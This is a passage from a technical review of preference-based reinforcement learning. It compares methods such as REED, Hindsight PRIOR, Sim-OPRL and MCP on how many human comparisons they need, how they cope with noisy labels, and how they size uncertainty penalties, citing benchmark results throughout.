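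UBP2 partly answers this objection by showing that a reward model trained on comparisons can replace the true reward in such a system. TD-MPC2 also predicts compact features, which takes much less computation than predicting whole images. But besides ranking two finished clips, the program must find actions that lead to the better one. Predicting consequences may be worth the computation for that purpose, even if ranking the clips doesn't require it.

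*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent with a much larger world model. Training starts with the world model, on videos and actions, then adds a policy and a reward model, and finally improves the policy on imagined rollouts alone. The Minecraft rewards come from recorded game data. In principle, a reward model trained on comparisons could replace them, but the published experiments don't test this. The results for MoP-RL and UBP2 may therefore understate what a current world model could do, and they provide little evidence on whether a person's comparisons would remain reliable under such heavy use of imagined experience.

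### Wrong, noisy and tied answers

Both MoP-RL and UBP2 learned only from synthetic labellers. Liu and colleagues list the lack of noisy answers and of a user study as limitations.

The evidence on model-free methods is better. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, defines several imperfect labellers. One gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. Another samples its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs more often on close pairs. A myopic labeller puts more weight on the end of a segment. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or call close pairs equal.

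*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) presents a way to improve the reward model's features and also tests plain PEBBLE with labellers of this kind. A score of 1 matches the return of a policy trained on the true reward. On Cheetah Run with 1,000 comparisons, PEBBLE scored 0.87 with perfect answers and 0.82 with either mistakes or noise, a difference well within the variation between runs. On another task, with 2,000 comparisons, the same error rate lowered its score by about 40%, from 0.94 to 0.55 with mistakes and 0.56 with noise.

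Answers of "equal" did no harm in either test, with scores of 0.91 and 1.1, and can be useful. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) added learning from equal answers to four model-free methods, including PEBBLE, RUNE and MRN, and the average reward rose by 27%, excluding extreme values. On one task, fewer than 5% of the comparisons had a clear winner, and the methods learned almost nothing until they could use the ties. On some tasks, however, results varied more between runs. MoP-RL's labeller skipped close pairs, so its results come only from the easier comparisons.

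The reward-learning method can also be designed to tolerate wrong answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses each batch of answers to rule out candidate reward functions. Its method matched or beat the leading methods when every answer was right, and did significantly better than they did when a high percentage were wrong. Because it concerns only the reward, a model-based system could in principle adopt it without changing its world model.

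It is unknown whether planning makes a system more or less sensitive to bad answers, and there are plausible arguments both ways. A planner searches many candidates for the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick ones the reward model overrates. If 512 candidates are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the candidate rated highest will be overrated by about 3 on average. A model-free policy also learns overrated behaviour, but gradually and through real experience.

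MoP-RL, by contrast, shows the person the planner's own candidates. Liu and colleagues argue that this lets the person correct the reward model quickly when it starts to rate bad behaviour highly. An overrated candidate is likely to come up for comparison soon, and if most answers are right, the error shouldn't last.

Labelling mistakes could cause a more specific problem for UBP2, because they shrink the differences between learned rewards. Suppose a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model but reverses one answer in ten. A reward model that fits the answers perfectly would then learn a gap of about 2.1 between two segments whose true gap is 5, and a gap of 0.78 where the true gap is 1. The order stays the same, so a planner that only maximises reward might not be much affected. But UBP2 adds uncertainty bonuses to the reward, and these would count for relatively more. Its automatic weights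 would not obviously correct for this, since they respond to the amount of uncertainty and not to the scale of the reward.

Nabail and colleagues didn't test this, and Liu and colleagues didn't test MoP-RL with any of B-Pref's imperfect labellers. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that model-based methods are either more or less robust to human error.

### Caution at test time and changed dynamics

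Nabail and colleagues also tried pessimism, by reversing the sign of the uncertainty bonuses when they tested the trained system.

| Task | Standard test | Cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee Button | 86.2 | 51.0 |
| Faucet Open | 89.5 | 85.9 |
| Sweep Into | 36.4 | 6.4 |
| Drawer Open | 77.7 | 30.8 |

Caution made all four results worse, three of them badly. Nabail and colleagues suggest that the ensembles' uncertainty is useful for guiding exploration but doesn't reliably measure risk. That seems likely, although their standard test uses the learned policy and the cautious one uses the planner. Testing the planner without a bonus would have shown how much of the drop comes from caution. In any case, a developer can't assume that reversing the sign of the bonus will make a world model trained with optimism safe.

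The environment may also change after training, for instance because a joint wears out or someone fits a heavier gripper. A separate world model ought to help. People's preferences would mostly stay the same, so the program could keep its reward model and relearn only the dynamics, without asking people new questions. Model-free methods can keep their reward model too, but they have to relearn the value function from real steps.

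None of the experiments with MoP-RL or UBP2 changes the dynamics between training and testing. If the dynamics did change, MoP-RL would need a new round of exploration, because its world model stays fixed. UBP2 would keep learning, but from a memory still full of transitions from the old environment. PEBBLE's memory would have the same problem, so it isn't obvious which method would recover first.

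Learning the dynamics and the preferences separately can also fail when the program can't observe the full state. It then has to infer the hidden part, such as the weight of a closed box, from its observations and its model of the dynamics. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies how errors in this inference affect a reward learned from comparisons. If the world model infers the wrong weight, the reward model will link the person's answer to a state that never occurred. A change in the dynamics could then make both models less accurate, and the program might have to repeat some of its questions.

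## Simulation experiments that use dynamics only to train the reward model

Training a policy only on real steps is the surest way to protect it from a bad world model. The program can still learn to predict what happens next, and use this to learn more from each comparison. Two methods from overlapping teams at Apple take this approach. REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) uses prediction to build better features for the reward model, while Hindsight PRIOR uses it to decide which moments in a segment to credit for a person's answer. Both start from PEBBLE and leave its policy training unchanged.

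### How REED learns from unlabelled steps

PEBBLE's reward model trains only on segments that someone has compared. Fifty comparisons, each between two 50-step segments, cover at most 5,000 steps, about 1% of the 500,000 that a simulated walker takes during training. The other steps were not compared, but each one records what an action led to. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used all of them. They suspected that people judge outcomes more than individual actions.

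Two separate parts of the network turn the state and the action into short lists of numbers, called features, and a third part merges these into joint features. One linear layer uses the joint features to predict the features of the next state, and another uses them to predict the reward. Since a linear layer can do little by itself, the joint features have to contain most of what the network has learned about the dynamics, and the reward layer can use that information.

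There are two versions of the prediction task. The distillation version pushes the predicted features to point in the same direction as the actual ones. The contrastive version has to pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\hat y,\,y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y,\,y_k)/\tau}}$$

where *ŷ* is the prediction, *y* the true next state and the *y*<sub>k</sub> are all the candidates. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point the same way. With REED's setting of τ = 0.005, a similarity of 0.90 with the true state and 0.89 with a single rival already gives the true one a probability of 88%.

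Training then alternates between prediction and preference:

1. The policy acts in the real environment for a while (20,000 steps on the walker).
2. The network trains to predict next-state features, using every step in memory.
3. The reward model copies the layers that it shares with this network.
4. The labeller compares the pairs of segments on which three reward models disagree most, and the rest of the loop runs as in PEBBLE.

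Step 2 comes before step 4 so that the loop chooses questions using the latest features. The loop needs no more environment steps than PEBBLE, but it takes more time and computation.

### How many comparisons REED saves

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, the fuller account of REED, reports experiments on three locomotion tasks with 50 to 2,000 comparisons and two Meta-World manipulation tasks with 2,500 to 20,000. The baselines are PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN and SURF, which adds automatically generated labels for pairs that the reward model predicts with high confidence. Each score is the policy's return divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training and over ten runs.

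The paper's main claim is that 50 comparisons with REED match 500 with existing methods on the three locomotion tasks. It also gives two results for 50 comparisons from a labeller that makes no mistakes. On Quadruped Walk, contrastive REED recovers 83% of the true-reward policy's performance, against 38% for PEBBLE. On Walker Walk, distillation REED recovers 66%, against 21% for PEBBLE. These figures show each version of REED on the task where it did better.

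| Task | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | Distillation REED, 50 | Contrastive REED, 50 | PEBBLE, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped Walk | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

By these averages, the tenfold saving holds only on Quadruped Walk. PEBBLE scores 0.86 there with 1,000 comparisons, so it needs nearly that many to match contrastive REED with 50. To match REED with 50 on Walker Walk, PEBBLE needs between 200 and 500 comparisons. On Cheetah Run it needs about 200, so the saving there is about fourfold, which is still large.

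The main table in the fuller paper lists the 0.83 under MRN and 0.31 under contrastive REED. The appendix and Metcalf and colleagues' earlier paper both list the 0.83 under REED, so the main table probably swaps the two entries. Swapping them back would raise contrastive REED's average in that table from 0.64 to 0.69 and lower MRN's from 0.57 to 0.52.

When learning from camera images, REED beat PEBBLE on all three locomotion tasks, using 50 comparisons to PEBBLE's 500. But PEBBLE barely learned from images, and neither method scored above 0.07 on Cheetah Run with 50 comparisons.

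Metcalf and colleagues also added REED to PrefPPO, a version of the 2017 method that learns only from fresh experience. With 50 comparisons, contrastive REED raised PrefPPO's score from 0.68 to 1.2 on Quadruped Walk and from 0.51 to 0.58 on Walker Walk, but lowered it slightly on Cheetah Run. The fuller paper attributes the generally smaller gains to slow learning, which leaves less varied behaviour in memory for the prediction task.

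The manipulation tasks have a similar problem because consecutive states look nearly the same. Distillation REED collapsed on both tasks by learning to give every state the same features, which made its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. The contrastive version did not collapse, because it has to pick the true next state from a set of candidates, and identical features would have left it guessing. With 2,500 comparisons, it raised the score on Button Press from 0.37 to 0.49, but with 20,000 it did worse than PEBBLE (0.65 against 0.72).

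### Whether the dynamics deserve the credit

REED adds a prediction task and also changes the network to encode state and action separately. The fuller paper therefore tests the new network without the prediction task.

| Task and comparisons | PEBBLE | New network only | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk, 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped Walk, 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Button Press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
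| Button Press, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The paper concludes that the new network makes no meaningful difference, which fits the locomotion rows. On the manipulation tasks, however, the new network alone beat full REED in three of the four rows, so the gain over PEBBLE there may have little to do with dynamics. The spread between runs (mostly 0.15 to 0.25) is too large to safely conclude that the prediction task did harm.

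In another test, the extra task doesn't involve dynamics. The network learns to match a camera image with a slightly distorted copy of that image instead of with the next state. On Walker Walk with 50 comparisons, this was no better than plain PEBBLE (both scored 0.06), while distillation REED scored 0.18. With 1,000 comparisons, PEBBLE scored 0.11, distorted images 0.46 and distillation REED 0.68. So with many comparisons, some of REED's benefit comes from having any extra task at all, but with few comparisons the benefit seems to come from predicting the next state. On Cheetah Run, distorted images did about as well as distillation REED.

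The features also seem to improve the reward model itself, beyond making joint training smoother. In a further experiment, a new policy was trained from scratch on a finished, frozen reward model. On Quadruped Walk with more than 200 comparisons, the new policy learned faster from REED's rewards than from the true reward. This can happen because the true reward is written by hand and is not necessarily the easiest one to learn from.

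REED did not always beat PEBBLE when some of the labeller's answers were wrong. With 50 comparisons on Walker Walk, a tenth of them labelled wrongly, both versions of REED scored 0.44, double PEBBLE's 0.22. On Quadruped Walk with 2,000 comparisons, the same error rate cut distillation REED's score from 1.3 to 0.47, below PEBBLE's 0.55, and contrastive REED's from 1.3 to 0.70. REED did better with labellers who err mainly when comparing segments of similar quality. Good features can't help much if a labeller marks a clearly worse segment as better.

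### Hindsight PRIOR and the credit for an answer

When a person compares two segments, their answer doesn't show which moment decided it. If they prefer a clip in which a robot arm opens a window, the reward model can fit that answer by rewarding the moment when the arm grips the handle, or the idle second before it. The reward model may need many more answers to tell these apart. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses a world model to make the choice of which moments to reward less arbitrary.

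Verma and Metcalf use a transformer as their world model. It predicts the next step by weighting all the earlier ones, and each weight, called attention, indicates how much the prediction drew on that step. They assume that the steps that matter most for the prediction also best summarise the behaviour, and that a person judging the clip attends to roughly the same steps.

For each segment in a comparison, the program computes the current total reward *Ĝ* and the attention α<sub>t</sub> on each step, averaged over the transformer's layers. It then sets a target reward of α<sub>t</sub>*Ĝ* for that step and adds the squared distance from these targets to the usual loss:

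$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2$$

Suppose a three-step segment has rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and attention of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The targets are then 0.06, 0.42 and 0.12. They still sum to 0.6, so the reward model can move to them without changing how well it fits the person's answer. If the total were negative, the step with the most attention would get the largest penalty, even if it was the only good step in a bad segment.

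The world model trains on the steps already stored in PEBBLE's memory. Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks, with five runs per task. They scored it much as REED was scored, but used success rates for the Meta-World tasks.

| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
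| Locomotion | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Hindsight PRIOR did 20% better than the average baseline on Meta-World and 15% better on locomotion tasks. Its lead over PEBBLE was largest on Cheetah Run (0.51 against 0.33) and Sweep Into (0.69 against 0.51). It had no lead over PEBBLE on Quadruped Walk, where REED gained most, and SURF did better than it on Walker Walk. On the manipulation task Window Open, Hindsight PRIOR with a fifth of the preference labels wrong beat PEBBLE with none wrong.

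Verma and Metcalf also checked where the gain comes from. Spreading the reward evenly over the segment performed about as well as PEBBLE, so it matters which steps get the credit. A version that made the reward model's features reflect the dynamics, without assigning credit, beat PEBBLE but not Hindsight PRIOR. That version has a similar idea to REED but a different training task, and REED was not among the baselines. Attention can indicate which steps matter but not whether they were good or bad, so the program learned nothing useful when λ was so large that the comparisons had little influence.

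Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what helps a world model make predictions may not matter to a person. For example, a robot arm might pass a few centimetres from someone's face while reaching for a cup. That moment may determine the person's preference, but it does little to predict where the arm ends up. Synthetic labellers can't reveal this mismatch unless the hidden reward includes it.

### What the policy gives up by not planning

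REED's experiments fix the number of environment steps and vary the number of comparisons, so they measure the reduction in comparisons fairly directly. Hindsight PRIOR's results are harder to interpret because the labeller answers a batch of questions at regular intervals while the policy trains, so comparisons increase along with steps. On Door Open, the policy reached full success after about 350,000 steps, against 550,000 for the baselines, so it used fewer steps and fewer comparisons. But a better reward model can only avoid steps that the policy would have wasted on a bad reward. The policy still has to try each action in the real environment, whereas MoP-RL and UBP2 can try thousands inside the world model first.

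In return, there are no imagined rollouts to exploit, and people can't reinforce an impossible shortcut of the kind Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe. Prediction errors can still do some harm. If REED wrongly predicts that a robot passes through a wall, pushing against the wall will have features similar to those of being on the far side, and the reward may be similar too. The policy might then keep pushing. But the robot actually stays where it is, and a person who sees the clip can rate it lower.

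REED and Hindsight PRIOR also can't show people a dangerous motion before the robot performs it, and unlike UBP2, they don't direct exploration toward uncertain dynamics.

None of the papers on these four methods compares the two designs directly. The REED and Hindsight PRIOR papers use only model-free baselines, and the papers on MoP-RL and UBP2 include neither REED nor Hindsight PRIOR. UBP2 and Hindsight PRIOR can be roughly compared through MRN, since both were tested against it on four of the same Meta-World tasks. UBP2 scored about 50% higher than MRN on average across these tasks, and Hindsight PRIOR about 22% higher. Planning may therefore have an advantage, but the two papers compute their scores differently, and UBP2 also benefited from its choice of questions.

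### Work from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent successor to REED addresses robots with many users, each of whom gives only a few unreliable labels. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first train an encoder on behaviour pooled across users to predict how the state changes in one step. They then freeze the encoder so that wrong labels can't distort its features. Finally, they train a small number of reward models on those features, one for each group of like-minded users, using labels that mark single segments as good or bad.

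The program groups users by how well each reward model predicts their labels. If two models are equally likely to match a user beforehand, and one gives each of the user's ten labels a probability of 0.7 while the other gives each 0.5, the first becomes about 29 times as likely to be the right match. Each reward model then trains mainly on its own group, with a small weight on everyone else to keep it from overfitting when its group is tiny. Kim and colleagues report that, in simulated locomotion, this method grouped users more accurately than other methods and produced policies that served users better than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. However, a frozen encoder can't adapt if people care about something that one-step prediction ignores.

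*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces one-step prediction with features that summarise where a policy tends to go in the long run. These features allow the program to derive a good policy for a new reward almost immediately. On two walker tasks, however, good knowledge of the dynamics did not make up for a poor reward model. The rewards fitted to comparisons bunched towards the middle of the range, and the returns were much lower than with the true reward.

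Yang and colleagues' remedy is to skip the separate reward model and search the features directly for the direction that best separates preferred segments from rejected ones. With the features fixed, this search involves a few hundred numbers and has no false optima. It is still a Bradley-Terry fit whose reward is a weighted sum of dynamics-based features, close to what REED's linear reward layer computes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against flexible reward networks than against REED's idea. They also found that the fixed features could lie far from the preferred segments, so they use the comparisons to adjust the features too.

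Work on credit assignment has moved towards other sources of knowledge. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights each step by how closely it resembles expert behaviour, which requires demonstrations but no world model. *PRIMT* (2025) uses large pre-trained models to generate extra variations of past behaviour, and reports rewards that track task progress more closely at each step.

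Other recent papers rarely compare their methods with REED or Hindsight PRIOR. *PB²* (2025) compares its method with PEBBLE, RUNE and three others, none of which uses dynamics to train the reward model. Neither do the baselines in *SENIOR* (2025), which improves how questions are chosen and how the agent explores. On one Meta-World task, Door Lock, SENIOR reached nearly 100% success with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. This reduction is about the same as REED's on Cheetah Run, but SENIOR does not predict the next state.

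## Experiments on logged data without further interaction

In most of the experiments so far, the program kept acting while it learned. In the offline setting, it takes no new environment steps and learns only from a log of past actions and outcomes, without rewards, and a limited number of preference comparisons. A hospital, for example, can't let a half-trained policy try out treatments on patients, but it may have years of records of what doctors did and what happened next.

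When an agent learns only from logged data, a world model can generate behaviour that the log lacks, for people to compare and for the policy to train on. It can't save environment steps, because the agent takes none. The model's errors matter more than they would if the agent could interact with the environment, because no new data will correct them.

### Asking about logged segments

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) presents Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), a method that uses no world model. A labeller compares pairs of segments from the log, and OPRL selects pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. If a fraction *p* of the models favour the first segment, the pair's score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at an even split. After the last comparison, the reward model assigns a reward to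 every transition in the log, and a standard offline algorithm trains the policy. The main experiments used advantage-weighted regression, which imitates logged actions but gives more weight to those that led to better outcomes.

The log doesn't have to contain the behaviour that people want. One log held 1,000 runs in which a cart with a hinged pole was controlled at random. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200, and the trained policy raised this to 111. When the goal was to spin the pole counter-clockwise, the figure rose from 72 to 190. Another log held only trips between random points in an open maze. From comparisons of these trips, the program learned to circle the maze indefinitely, although no logged segment completed a lap. The policy joins parts of different trips that pass through the same place. This weakens one argument for world models, because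 a model-free method can also produce new behaviour from old data.

In a pilot study, six people taught the program a goal in a maze. The best version scored 122.6, which is 87% of the way from the score for random actions (44.8) to the score with the true reward (134.6). All six people also managed to teach the circling behaviour.

Shin and colleagues also found that results on the usual tests often depend little on the reward. They replaced every reward in 17 logs from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, with zero or a constant. By their measure, this did little harm on 12 of the logs. On one log of a simulated hopper, training with the constant reward scored slightly higher than training with the true one (1,193 against 1,152). When a log contains mostly competent behaviour, an offline algorithm can do well by imitating it, whatever the reward, so a good score on such a log is weak evidence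 that the reward model is good. On four of the five logs where the reward did matter, asking about the pairs with the most disagreement worked better than asking about random pairs.

### Asking about imagined rollouts

Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, collects preferences over rollouts from a world model instead of logged runs. Their smallest test environment, the Star MDP, shows why. It has a handful of states and a log of 40 runs along two routes. Both routes pass through a state with a negative reward, so comparing them reveals little about that state. The best route avoids it by combining parts of the two logged routes. A world model trained on the log can generate this route, and a person can then compare it with one that goes through the bad state.

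The practical algorithm works as follows.

1. Five world models train on different random samples of the log. The uncertainty *u*<sub>T</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the largest difference between any two models' predictions, multiplied by the largest possible return, *R*<sub>max</sub>.
2. For each of five reward models, the program finds the policy that does best in the world model when it subtracts λ<sub>T</sub>*u*<sub>T</sub> from the reward. This gives five candidate policies.
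3. It runs each candidate ten times in the world model. From these rollouts, it picks the pair whose outcome the reward models disagree about most.
4. The labeller compares the pair, the reward models retrain, and the program returns to step 2. To save computation, it collects answers in batches.
5. Once the budget has run out, the final policy trains in the world model on the reward

$$\hat R - \big(\lambda_T u_T + \lambda_R u_R\big)$$

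where *R̂* is the reward models' average for the current state and action, and *u*<sub>R</sub> is their largest disagreement.

The method uses optimistic estimates of reward to choose which behaviours to ask about. A candidate only has to be best under one of the five reward models, so any behaviour that might turn out to be the best can come up for comparison. Uncertainty about transitions always counts against a candidate, because the person's answers can't reduce it. When choosing the final policy, the method penalises uncertainty about both reward and transitions, because no more answers will come.

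OPRL selects questions on which the reward models disagree, which may concern behaviour that no good policy would show, whereas Sim-OPRL selects questions only about policies that could still be the best. Sim-OPRL's penalty also partly protects against the risk, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe, that a person approves an impossible shortcut. It steers Sim-OPRL away from shortcuts that the five world models disagree about, but not from ones that all five wrongly predict.

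Pace and colleagues mention another advantage in medicine, where access to records is tightly controlled. Experts could judge synthetic patients instead of real ones, though this would work only if the synthetic patients were medically plausible.

### How many comparisons imagined rollouts save

The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best return, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over six runs. The last column is for an approximate version of Preference-based Optimistic Planning, which runs its policies in the real environment.

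| Environment | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | With real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer preference comparisons than the other offline methods in every environment. Relative to the better version of OPRL, it reduced the number by a factor of 7.5 on the Star MDP and 2.9 on the sepsis simulator, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in the other three environments.

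The sepsis simulator has 1,440 patient states. At each step, the program switches antibiotics, a blood-pressure drug and ventilation on or off. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. Two logged patients who both survive therefore have the same return, and comparing them gives the reward model very little information. This may partly explain why OPRL needed 642 comparisons.

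Pace and colleagues ran OPRL inside their own system, so both methods in the table trained the final policy in the same kind of world model. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of where the questions come from. It doesn't compare model-based with model-free learning, so it doesn't show whether the original OPRL, which has no world model, would have needed more or fewer answers.

The method with access to the real environment also had the advantage that each question brought in new transitions, which improved its world model. On the sepsis simulator, it needed a third as many comparisons as Sim-OPRL. Using it on a real ward, however, would mean treating patients with policies chosen partly because their outcomes were uncertain. Collecting an extra 150 comparisons would be a small burden if it avoided that. All the labels came from the true reward, so the results don't show how well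 doctors could compare patients generated by a world model.

### Without pessimism, or with a worse log

Pace and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the Star MDP. Returns fell when they removed pessimism from the final policy. One state is missing from the log, so the world model has no basis for predicting how to reach it, and a policy without the pessimism penalty may still try to go there. Returns also fell when they removed pessimism only from the choice of imagined behaviour to ask about, because some questions then covered behaviour that the world model couldn't predict reliably. Choosing any two candidates instead of the most informative pair also did worse.

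They also varied the logged data. With fewer logged transitions on the Star MDP, both Sim-OPRL and OPRL needed many more preference comparisons, as predicted by the theorem on the trade-off between transitions and comparisons. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they used logs from a random policy, from a moderately good one, and from a mixture of moderate and expert behaviour.

| HalfCheetah log | Comparisons needed: OPRL | Comparisons needed: Sim-OPRL | Score after 30 comparisons: OPRL | Score after 30 comparisons: Sim-OPRL |
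|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71 | 50 | 47 | 49 |
| Medium | 49 | 36 | 63 | 69 |
| Medium and expert | 45 | 30 | 72 | 80 |

After 30 comparisons, Sim-OPRL was ahead by 2, 6 and 8 points on the three logs, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three. The quality of the log made far more difference on this task than the source of the questions, since replacing the random log with the best one raised Sim-OPRL's score by 31 points.

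Pace and colleagues attribute the lower scores on poor logs to worse world models, but imitation could also contribute. The penalty draws the policy towards logged behaviour, which is already good in the better logs. When Shin and colleagues trained on a medium HalfCheetah log with a constant reward, their algorithm scored 3,984, compared with 4,096 with the true reward. A policy trained in a world model may behave differently, but a run with a constant reward would have been a useful check on the effect of imitation.

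The world model and the reward model also learn little from a log in which every run on the Star MDP follows the best route, because the runs are nearly identical. Both models were most accurate with logs of middling quality. The best policies mostly came from logs closer to optimal, because accuracy matters most in the states that the final policy visits.

### Other ways to get more from each answer

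A world model can also supply extra comparisons without more human labels. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates pairs of imagined rollouts and labels them with the current reward model. It keeps only the pairs on which the ensemble is confident and its members agree, then trains the reward model on these and the human-labelled pairs. The policy itself is trained on the logged data with an ordinary offline algorithm. *LEASE* reports performance comparable to a baseline's while using fewer human comparisons.

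The extra labels contain no new information about what the person wants. They extend the reward model's existing predictions to states the person never saw, which helps if those predictions are right but reinforces the errors if they are wrong. The tests also used D4RL, where matching a baseline is weak evidence that the learned reward is good unless a constant reward does badly on the same logs.

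Better questions don't necessarily require a world model. *OPRIDE* (2026) presents a method for choosing questions from within the log. It gives an example of two actions with very different estimated rewards, neither of which the best policy would take. Comparing them may improve the reward model a lot without improving the policy. Sim-OPRL addresses the same problem by focusing on candidate policies.

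OPRIDE scored 93.3 on a bin-picking task from Meta-World, and OPRL scored 82.0. On a button-pressing task, the scores were 77.7 and 51.7. OPRIDE also beat OPRL on a basketball task, by 61.4 to 11.7, but two other methods scored above 80 there. The baselines didn't include Sim-OPRL, so it is unclear how much of Sim-OPRL's saving a method could achieve without imagined questions.

### Why the penalty has no natural size

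Sim-OPRL subtracts world-model uncertainty from reward, so the two need a common unit. Unlike a programmed reward, a reward learned from comparisons may not come with a unit.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which reward functions would still fit after unlimited data, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use. For example, error-free answers don't determine the scale of the rewards, since multiplying all rewards by ten leaves every answer the same.

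A less obvious change, called potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(*s*) to every state and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Over a run, the added terms almost all cancel. After three steps, the discounted total has changed by

$$\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As the run gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero and the shift depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every run from a given state by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that combining shaping with positive scaling is equivalent to multiplying the returns by a positive factor and adding an offset.

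Neither change affects which policy is best, so ordinary planning works under both. When planning includes a penalty, however, a change of scale can change which plan is chosen. Suppose plan A has a learned return of 3 and a penalty of 1.5, while plan B has a return of 2 and a penalty of 0.2. The planner compares 1.5 with 1.8 and picks B. If the reward model had learned the same order on a scale ten times larger, the planner would compare 28.5 with 19.8 and pick A. We can't tell from error-free answers which scale is right.

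Training doesn't fix the scale of the rewards either. On a correctly ordered pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 when the gap between the reward totals is 1 and about 0.00005 when the gap is 10. If the labels contain no errors, the reward model can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up its rewards. Unless something limits their size, longer training weakens the penalty relative to the rewards, even if the penalty's weight stays the same.

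Inconsistent answers help to fix the scale, and the theory then suggests a size for the penalty. Pace and colleagues prove that with both weights equal to 1, a policy's penalised return in the world model never exceeds its real return. This holds only if the uncertainty estimates are large enough to cover the errors, which an ensemble can't guarantee. In practice, they set λ<sub>T</sub> to 0.5 and λ<sub>R</sub> to 0.1 on the two smallest environments, and both to 1 on the sepsis simulator. Tuning the weights by trial and error would take environment steps, which the offline setting rules out.

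The offset causes less trouble. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, or the choice between policies if all episodes last equally long. But if episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the policy for making them last longer. The constant can also distort the penalty through *R*<sub>max</sub>. For example, shifting per-step rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range 100 to 101 makes *R*<sub>max</sub>, and therefore *u*<sub>T</sub>, 101 times larger. A designer can avoid this by first shifting and rescaling the learned reward to a fixed range. A given weight then means roughly the same thing across tasks, but the designer still has to choose it.

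### Model-based Conservative Planning

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the offset by judging a policy relative to the logged behaviour. Their method, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), first fits a reward model *r̂* and a world model *T̂* to the log and its comparisons. It then alternates between two steps. One alters both models to make the current policy look as bad as possible next to the log, at a cost for departing from the original fits. The other shifts the policy towards actions that do well even in the altered models. Together, the steps aim to solve

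$$\max_\pi \min_{r,\,T}\; J_{T,r}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[r] + \lambda_1 D(r,\hat r) + \lambda_2 D(T,\hat T)$$

Here *J*<sub>T,r</sub>(π) is the policy's return under dynamics *T* and reward *r*, the second term is the average return of logged runs under the same reward, and each *D* measures the departure from a fitted model on the logged data. If the runs have equal length, adding a constant to *r* changes the first two terms by the same amount, so the constant cancels. The scale of *r* still matters, because *D*(*T*, *T̂*) is in units of probability and the returns are in units of reward. Wang and Zhou limit the scale with a reward network whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1.

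They prove that, compared with any policy the log covers, the learned policy falls short by at most an amount of order

$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{\kappa\,C_R}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{H\,(C_T + M)}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

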